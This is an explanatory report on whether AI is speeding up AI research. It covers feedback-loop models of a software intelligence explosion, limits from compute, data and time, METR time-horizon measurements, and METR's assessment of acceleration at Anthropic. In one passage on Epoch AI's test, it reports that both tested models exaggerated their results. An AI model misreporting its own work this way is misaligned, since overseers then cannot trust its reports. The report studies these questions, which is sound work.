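R = (gain in research productivity × share that reaches the next system) ÷ increase in difficulty

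Suppose an improvement in AI could make research 30 per cent more productive, but slow reviews and failed tests waste half of that gain. If the improvement also makes further progress 10 per cent harder, R is 0.30 × 0.5 ÷ 0.10 = 1.5, and the effects grow with each round. If it makes further progress 20 per cent harder, R is 0.75 and the effects shrink.

R and r are closely related. In Jones's equation with full automation, the gain corresponds to m and the increase in difficulty to b, so R equals r if nothing is lost between a discovery and the next working system. Burtsev's version includes those losses, which a company could reduce by testing faster even if its AI researchers didn't improve. It also applies to partly automated research. Burtsev notes that Cunningham and colleagues independently arrived at a closely related threshold.

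Rapid progress isn't evidence that R is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that doubles its research spending makes faster progress without changing R, just as a crowded city can have many infections while an epidemic is shrinking. Conversely, if R has only just passed 1, the acceleration may at first be too small to notice, especially when each round takes a long time. A steep rise in benchmark scores therefore doesn't show whether AI progress sustains itself.

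R can also rise above 1 and fall again. As researchers exhaust one approach to AI, further progress gets harder until the added difficulty outweighs the gains, although a new approach could start another period of acceleration. Burtsev's simulations include such temporary explosions, but their dates are not forecasts because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different outcomes.

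Companies also learn from each other, which estimates for a single company miss. Suppose two AI companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements, so neither could sustain an acceleration alone. If each also gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs, the combined R is 1.1. Someone measuring only one company's own improvements would then expect progress to fade, even though the industry as a whole was accelerating.

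## Can software progress outrun limits on computing power, data and time?

A company that multiplied its AI researchers a hundredfold would still have the same chips. The researchers would have to share them for experiments, wait for training runs to finish and learn from the existing data. Research might speed up a hundredfold, tenfold or hardly at all, depending on how well extra thought can make up for limited computing power, data and time.

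### Replacing experiments with thought

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula gives equal weight to computing power K and research labour L:

research output = (½K^p + ½L^p)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Here σ is the elasticity. If it is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. Suppose K stays at 1 and L grows from 1 to 100. At an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.005), or 1.98. Output can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, however large L gets. At an elasticity of 2, p is ½ and output is (0.5 + 5)², or about 30.

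| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

There is a limit whenever the elasticity is below 1, but it can be very high if the elasticity is close to 1.

According to Whitfill and Wu, a fixed stock of chips doesn't prevent a software intelligence explosion if the elasticity is above 1. An explosion then requires only that r, the returns to research effort, exceed 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, only labour's share of the weight counts, so with equal weights r would have to exceed 2. If it is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find, and in that case human researchers could have started an explosion without AI. They find this implausible. But research could still speed up enormously with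 an elasticity below 1 before it reached a high limit.

The same reasoning applies to tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli derives a formula for the most that research capacity could grow if computing power were unlimited but people still had to do some of the tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, capacity could grow at most fourfold if AI does half the tasks and a hundredfold if it does 90 per cent.

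### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity for AI research from data on staff, wages, computing power and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that computing power and staff are easy to substitute for each other. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, high enough for AI researchers to make up for a shortage of chips.

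Whitfill and Wu then repeated the analysis using the number of large experiments a company could run instead of its raw computing power. Suppose a company has a hundred times as many chips as before, but its largest training run also needs a hundred times as much computing power. If useful experiments have to be about as large as that training run, the company can't do any more of them. Better algorithms don't help, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion.

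Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as we would expect if researchers' work could not replace experiments. The estimate of how easily one can replace the other is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

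The two versions still gave very different answers when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024, used only the years from 2020 or looked only at DeepMind. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, however, the optimistic first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the lower estimate implies a limit on output, although with equal weights that limit would be roughly 300 times the original output.

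The data are too weak to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing power each company used for research. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on computing power for research as for training in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge. The first estimate has a different weakness. If raw computing power were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

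### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. That alone wouldn't remove the limit, because a fixed amount of computing power would still allow only a fixed number of experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, removing it would require AI researchers to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that smaller and smaller experiments were enough.

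Small experiments have misled researchers before. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan published rules for dividing computing power between larger models and more training data. Two years later, another team found that the rules recommended too little data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies traced the error to the small size of the original models, an incomplete count of their parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a poorly chosen training setting. A larger workforce might have caught the second and third mistakes without more chips, but the first is hard to avoid when computing power is scarce.

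Some improvements need no large experiment. Flash Attention, for example, reorganises a transformer's calculations so that they finish sooner with the same results, so developers can check it without training a large model. Chan and colleagues also suggest that researchers could design experiments that use less computing power or turn to approaches that depend less on it. Nobody knows how much progress is possible in these ways.

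Researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. The gain depends on how many of today's experiments are wasted. If one in ten now leads to an improvement, perfect choices would produce at most ten times as many improvements from the same number of experiments, though each improvement could also be larger.

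### Algorithms that need large computers

A fixed stock of chips could also reduce the value of new algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computing power it then needed to reach the same performance.

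All the tested changes combined, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for other changes still left the total below 100.

Most of the missing gain appeared when researchers trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power. By extrapolation, the switch to transformers made training 352 times as efficient at the scale of 2023's training runs. Correcting the 2020 rules on data contributed a factor of 3.7 and everything else a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,400. The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88 per cent of the total, measured in doublings.

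An algorithm can therefore seem to improve when only computing power is growing. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains ever larger models with one unchanging design, a variant of the transformer. The design's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. If the company stopped adding computing power, the advantage over the LSTM would stop growing.

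Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could substantially slow algorithmic progress. They add that some excellent algorithms may look useless in small experiments, so researchers with too few chips might never discover them. But their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so they had to extrapolate a long way to get their figures for 2023. They also leave out progress after 2023, and gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason longer before answering.

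Some forecasts go further and assume that algorithmic progress depends on investment in computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make this assumption to study how AI progress would change if that investment slowed. The assumption rules out a software-only explosion in their model, so the model isn't further evidence against one.

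Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent algorithms inflate estimates of r but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably compare new algorithms with last year's, not with those of 2012, so extra chips have had little time to exaggerate the gain. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with three times as much computing power as its 2025 model. The 2025 algorithms would have needed about 3.3 times the 2026 model's computing power to match it. If the company had kept its training run at the 2025 size, the new algorithms would have reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 2.5.

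A factor of 2.5 is about a quarter fewer doublings than 3.3. Because r depends on doublings, this difference would lower an r of 1.2 to about 0.9, enough to turn an explosion into a slowdown. The numbers are invented, so the real correction could be much smaller or larger. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to calculate it.

### How much recent progress came from algorithms

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that better software has mattered more than larger training runs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable available. Outsiders had usually overestimated the number. It includes reinforcement learning as well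 as initial training, according to a clarification cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply to that post notes that the company's largest models may still have used more.

Outside estimates of software progress vary with the method. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* finds that developers need about six times less computing power for training each year to reach the same capability. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times. It looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power and includes improvements made after initial training.

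Kaplan's account supports the view that software can advance quickly without much larger training runs, but those advances may still require more chips. A company could keep its final training run the same size and use ten times as many chips for the experiments that improve it. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives an idea of how much this could matter, using a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

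software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With an elasticity of 1, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress about 13 times as fast if computing power stays fixed, and a hundred times as fast if computing power also grows a hundredfold. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. Accounting for this reduces AI's share of Anthropic's recent acceleration from METR's estimate of 80 per cent to less than half.

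### How short a round can get

Even with plenty of chips, each round of the feedback loop takes time. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the gains add up without limit and the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period.

The table gives the total number of months needed if the first round takes a year. In the second column, each round takes half as long as the one before. In the third, the rounds take 12 months, 12/2, 12/3, 12/4 and so on. In the last, the round length halves until it reaches a minimum of one month.

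| Rounds completed | Each round half as long | 12, 6, 4, 3 … months | Halving, with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.3 | 27.4 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 24.0 | 35.1 | 28.5 |
| 100 | 24.0 | 62.2 | 118.5 |
| 1,000 | 24.0 | 89.8 | 1,018.5 |

Infinitely many rounds fit into two years only in the second column. The rounds in the third column also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total time has no upper limit. Even if each of them made AI a million times as capable, its capability would still be finite on any given date. In the second column, even small gains would add up to infinity within two years, provided that their total had no limit.

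Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. The fastest improvement loops change only a small part of the system, and their gains soon run out if everything else stays the same.

Even if rounds of improvement could not get shorter than one month, month-long rounds that each doubled the efficiency of AI software would bring a 4,096-fold gain in a year. Ord considers it quite plausible that growth would accelerate while automation shortened the rounds, continue at a fast exponential rate once they reached their minimum length, and finally level off. If each round instead added a fixed amount of efficiency, growth would become linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

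Better algorithms could shorten training runs, but a company that uses the gain to train a better model gives up some or all of the time saved. With a fourfold improvement in training efficiency, it could train an equally capable model in a quarter of the time or a better model in the same time. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the wait companies could avoid by improving existing models instead of training new ones.

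### Work that has to wait

Adding researchers doesn't necessarily shorten a round of improvements. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them, test them and repeat the process.

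Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, sees two obstacles of this kind in AI research. First, some calculations in an experiment can't start until earlier ones finish. With more chips a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or better methods to finish each one sooner. Second, researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

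AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, without years of training, and they can share code and results. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time gain in how many can usefully work together. After that, companies would have to keep inventing better ways to divide the work, which is also a research problem. Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

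The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how fast these methods improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual models still apply.
- If they improve more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

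Historical estimates of r can't show which of these is right, because human research teams have never grown fast enough to test the limit. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes one way the limit could take effect late. A growing AI workforce might do the most easily divided tasks first, so that each further increase in its size would help less than the last.

Trammell proposes a direct test: give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. Researchers could see how large a group can get before extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. They could run this test without waiting for an explosion to begin, although results from a small, well-defined problem might not hold for research that is harder to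 divide.

### Data that models can make for themselves

If internet text runs short after 2028, companies can pay experts to write more examples, but experts may struggle to demonstrate work that a superhuman system should do better than they can.

When a computer can check the answers, models can produce their own training examples. Suppose a model solves a difficult mathematics problem in 2 out of 100 attempts. Developers can train it on the two correct solutions, which no person had to write, and it may succeed more often next time. If all 100 attempts fail, it has no correct solution to learn from. Every attempt also uses computing power, so when the number of chips is fixed, this method eases the shortage of data but leaves less computing power for other work.

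Much of AI research suits this method because its tests are quick. But Ord warns that without a clear way to rate answers, current training methods might fail even with unlimited computing power. Some information is also missing from any text a model could learn from, such as skills that people find hard to put into words and knowledge specific to a particular workplace.

In biology, ideas often have to be tested on living things. Suppose a system needs a thousand successive rounds of trial and correction to master a skill. This takes less than 17 hours if each test lasts a minute, but 38 years if each test is a two-week experiment on growing cells. A laboratory can run many experiments at once, but that doesn't help when each one depends on the result of the last.

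*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a huge increase in thinking could still bring dramatic progress in many fields that depend on physical experiments. In the model that economist Benjamin Jones presents in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the gain in each field depends on how many of its tasks AI can do, how well AI does them and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are. Under this model, a software explosion could make AI much better at programming and mathematics while its knowledge of new drugs still grew only as fast as laboratory work allowed.

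## How far AI research is automated and whether it has sped up

AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google, but the two companies have given different accounts of how much this speeds up their progress. The evidence covers how much code AI writes, which tasks it can complete, how much it multiplies a researcher's output (the uplift), and how fast a company's models improve. The effect usually shrinks from each of these measures to the next. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates that eight times as much code could make researchers about 2.8 times as productive, which might make research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast.

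### Code written by AI

The amount of code each Anthropic engineer produced stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says it first rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day to the company's codebase as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of this code, according to Tom's Hardware.

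Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. An AI may write twenty lines where a person would write ten, and code that passes its tests can still be too poor to use. In March 2026, METR found that maintainers of open-source projects would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

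The amount of supervision is more informative, because if an engineer has to check every change, the work can't go faster than the engineer can read. Anthropic reports that the share of work Claude does with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google still needed a person to steer or contribute in October. People were still closely involved in most of the work at both companies, but the companies may define supervision differently, so these numbers don't show which is further ahead.

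### Time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete, where length is the time a task takes a person. It gives AI agents software and research tasks, most of which it has also timed people doing. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50 per cent chance of success. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though it may finish them much sooner.

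*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few tasks that were hard for the newest models, and METR had to estimate how long many of the longest tasks would take humans.

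Growth in time horizons has sped up. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months.

One reanalysis suggests that the trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the measured human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human testers were consistently faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of about 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could really be about 5 hours or about 28.

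In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a different problem in results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in horizons as models passed through the easier range may be due more to the tasks than to the pace of AI progress.

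*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports an updated measurement with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing tests is part of AI research, so long time horizons on programming tasks don't mean that AI can do the rest of a researcher's job.

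### Research tasks inside the companies

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up or release a system. OpenAI's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company expected its overall progress to speed up less than these activities.

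Agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 days of work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work people hand to agents. It doesn't mean that each researcher has gained three colleagues, because some of the work may be wrong, and some may be things nobody would have paid a person to do.

The agents' performance was uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November in which they completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take people two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running models. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day.

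The main evidence in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is that agents do much worse on real work than METR's trend suggests. Naam estimates from the trend that the best models in September 2026 should have succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of 26.7 hours. In OpenAI's internal data, the length was about 12 minutes, and in Google's it was about 9. Comparing the same models reduces the gap, but the estimates from METR's trend are still 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

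This is good evidence that benchmark results don't necessarily carry over to a company's daily work. The size of the gap is less informative, because it depends on the 80 per cent standard. If a quarter of staff requests were impossible, perhaps because a file was missing, even a perfect agent couldn't reach 80 per cent, however short the tasks were. At a 50 per cent standard, OpenAI's agents look much better, since they complete nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours. Naam also notes that Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, so its agents could be further ahead.

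### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested research ability directly by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every participant. Compared with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, meaning it needed about 43 per cent as much computing power for a comparable result. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

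If an AI system can choose experiments this well in a company's own research, it could help with the shortage of chips, because the company could learn as much as if it had more than twice the computing power for experiments. But all the tasks came with a problem to solve, and a company also has to decide which problems to use its chips on.

Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It gave two models thousands of dollars each for experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both exaggerated their results. Two newer models came closer to matching the method, but they already knew about it, so their results are weak evidence that they could invent one.

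These findings are compatible. An AI system can be excellent at picking the next experiment within an approach and still fail to find a new approach. Similarly, the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested could do all the engineering but gave up promising directions too early. However, the tests used different models, and both the Epoch AI and Kirgis experiments covered very few research questions. Those experiments show that the systems tested couldn't replace a research team, while *TasteVal* suggests that at least one of the missing skills is improving quickly.

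### How much faster researchers work

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that randomly assigned whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. This result is too old to describe current tools, but it shows how wrong people can be about their own productivity.

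METR couldn't simply repeat the trial with later tools because too many developers preferred to keep using AI, which Kwa takes as a sign that the benefit had become large. In a survey published in May 2026, engineers and researchers typically said that AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). The gain in value matters more for research, because finishing a minor task sooner may not achieve much. Looking back, they estimated that AI had increased the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold in March 2026. If they overestimated as much as the developers in the trial did, the twofold gain would be about 1.4-fold.

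Surveys inside AI companies have further problems. METR (2026) reviewed one that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report, objected to the small sample and the wording of the questions, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold productivity gain. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI would then have to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, with the same speed-up in meetings, writing and thinking as in coding. The article calls this very unlikely.

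Kwa's estimate avoids surveys and begins with the eightfold rise in code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else. If code and other work contribute equally to research, the uplift is:

8^0.5 = 2.83

This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between coding and other work. Kwa finds that other assumptions hardly change the answer:

| Elasticity | Code written per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
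|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times as much | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times as much | 83% | 2.91 |

When the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less time coding. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would need AI to have made coding extremely fast, which would free a lot of time for everything else. When the elasticity is high, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a smaller coding speed-up is enough to explain the same amount of code. These effects almost cancel, so the elasticity makes little difference to the estimated overall speed-up.

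The calculation's weakest assumption is that the new code is as valuable as the old. In METR's 2025 trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code for similar work. Correcting for this would reduce Anthropic's increase from eightfold to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to around 2. Some of the new code may also add minor conveniences that nobody would have coded by hand. Kwa settles on an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, but notes that others at METR disagree. AI also helps with other work, which would raise the total.

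### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside investigation of whether AI has sped up a company's progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time people examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. The data covered benchmark scores, staffing, AI use and the computing power used for training. METR saw the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

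METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed, and different assumptions produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the benchmarks alone can't show whether the pace rose slightly or nearly tripled.

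When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the original calculation made Anthropic's earlier models look weaker than they were, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later improvement look larger.

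It also matters whether progress has become permanently faster or made one large jump. Much of the gain coincides with Mythos, a line of models larger than Anthropic's earlier ones. The scores of newer, unreleased models make it harder to believe that Mythos brought a jump and progress otherwise continued at the old pace. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one could argue this from the public models alone. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) plots the scores again and finds that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits them well.

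METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but could now try many more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share is less than half, including the effect of the extra computing power that more productive researchers attract.

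Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching its conclusion, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgement about much of it. One reason to trust it is that, according to Mowshowitz, the result surprised METR's own staff. Ryan Greenblatt had expected an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Even so, the estimate of 80 per cent is a guess that outsiders can't check. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on more complex work may have accelerated less.

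Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It also said it was less confident about this than before because its tests had become too easy for its models. In the confidential version of the report, Anthropic called a speedup of more than two times plausible, Brinsa writes. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

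### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than progress as a whole. The reasoning in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, runs as follows:

1. AI becomes more capable through better software and through more computing power for training. If only software speeds up, it has to go more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a factor of two to three to allow for uncertainty in METR's result.
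2. Better software requires experiments as well as researchers. If labour and computing power matter equally, making software progress two to three times as fast takes a labour uplift of two squared to three squared, or four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. The uplift therefore has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, and by now it may need to be about ten.

Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to having researchers live through ten days for every day in the outside world. This differs from having ten times as many employees, who would have to coordinate with one another.

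The first step is sound, but the result depends on how much of normal progress comes from software. If software and training computing power each contribute half, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, because 3 × ½ + ½ = 2. If software contributes two-thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough, and if it contributes nearly everything, about twice as fast is enough. Anthropic may be nearer to this last case, since Kaplan reports that algorithms have dominated recent progress.

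The second step is more sensitive to assumptions. With Greenblatt's weights, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, the required uplift is about 3.5 to 7.4. If labour's weight were one-third, it would be 8 to 27. If labour and computing power were hard to substitute, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double the pace of software progress. METR's result would then be very hard to explain through faster researchers alone. If AI did cause the doubling, computing power probably limits research less than this elasticity implies, or AI helps in other ways, such as choosing experiments that need fewer chips.

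A rough calculation supports the third step. Suppose software normally becomes three times as efficient each year. At double speed it becomes nine times as efficient, so after a year it is three times as efficient as it would have been. If each doubling of research effort doubles software quality, researchers then need three times as much effort to keep up that pace. A fourfold uplift would have to become about sevenfold after six months and twelvefold after a year. Cotra's figure of ten lies between the two, but it would be lower if ideas get harder to find more slowly than this assumes.

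The least certain part of the argument is its starting point, a doubling of the pace of progress. The table below applies the first two steps to METR's different estimates. The calculations assume that AI causes 80 per cent of the acceleration, that software normally provides half of all progress, and that labour and computing power matter equally in research.

| Overall acceleration | Acceleration from AI alone | Software speed-up needed | Researcher uplift needed |
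|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 6.0 |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 4.04 | 16 |

If AI causes only 40 per cent of the acceleration, the uplift for METR's main estimate of 1.9 falls from 6 to about 3. The third step would raise all these numbers somewhat.

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure of about 12. But the number comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji on the company's messaging system, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. It is also much higher than the growth in code suggests. In Kwa's simplest model, a tenfold uplift from coding agents alone would require a hundredfold increase in code. If code had risen twentyfold by October, a tenfold uplift would also require all other research work to go five times as fast. That seems unlikely given the models' poor results on tasks that need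 judgement. An uplift of about three to six fits the evidence better than one of ten, though ten isn't impossible.

Even the lower figures would be important. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, compared with the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra thinks the company has already passed this threshold, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it. Passing it would not show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because that depends on how much each new model adds to research.

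### Evidence from other companies

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt, its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The News International reported the remark in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

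Both statements could be true, because Google's progress might have slowed without AI's help as ideas got harder to find. A steady trend is evidence that AI had not yet made Google's progress much faster than before, but it doesn't show that AI is useless for research.

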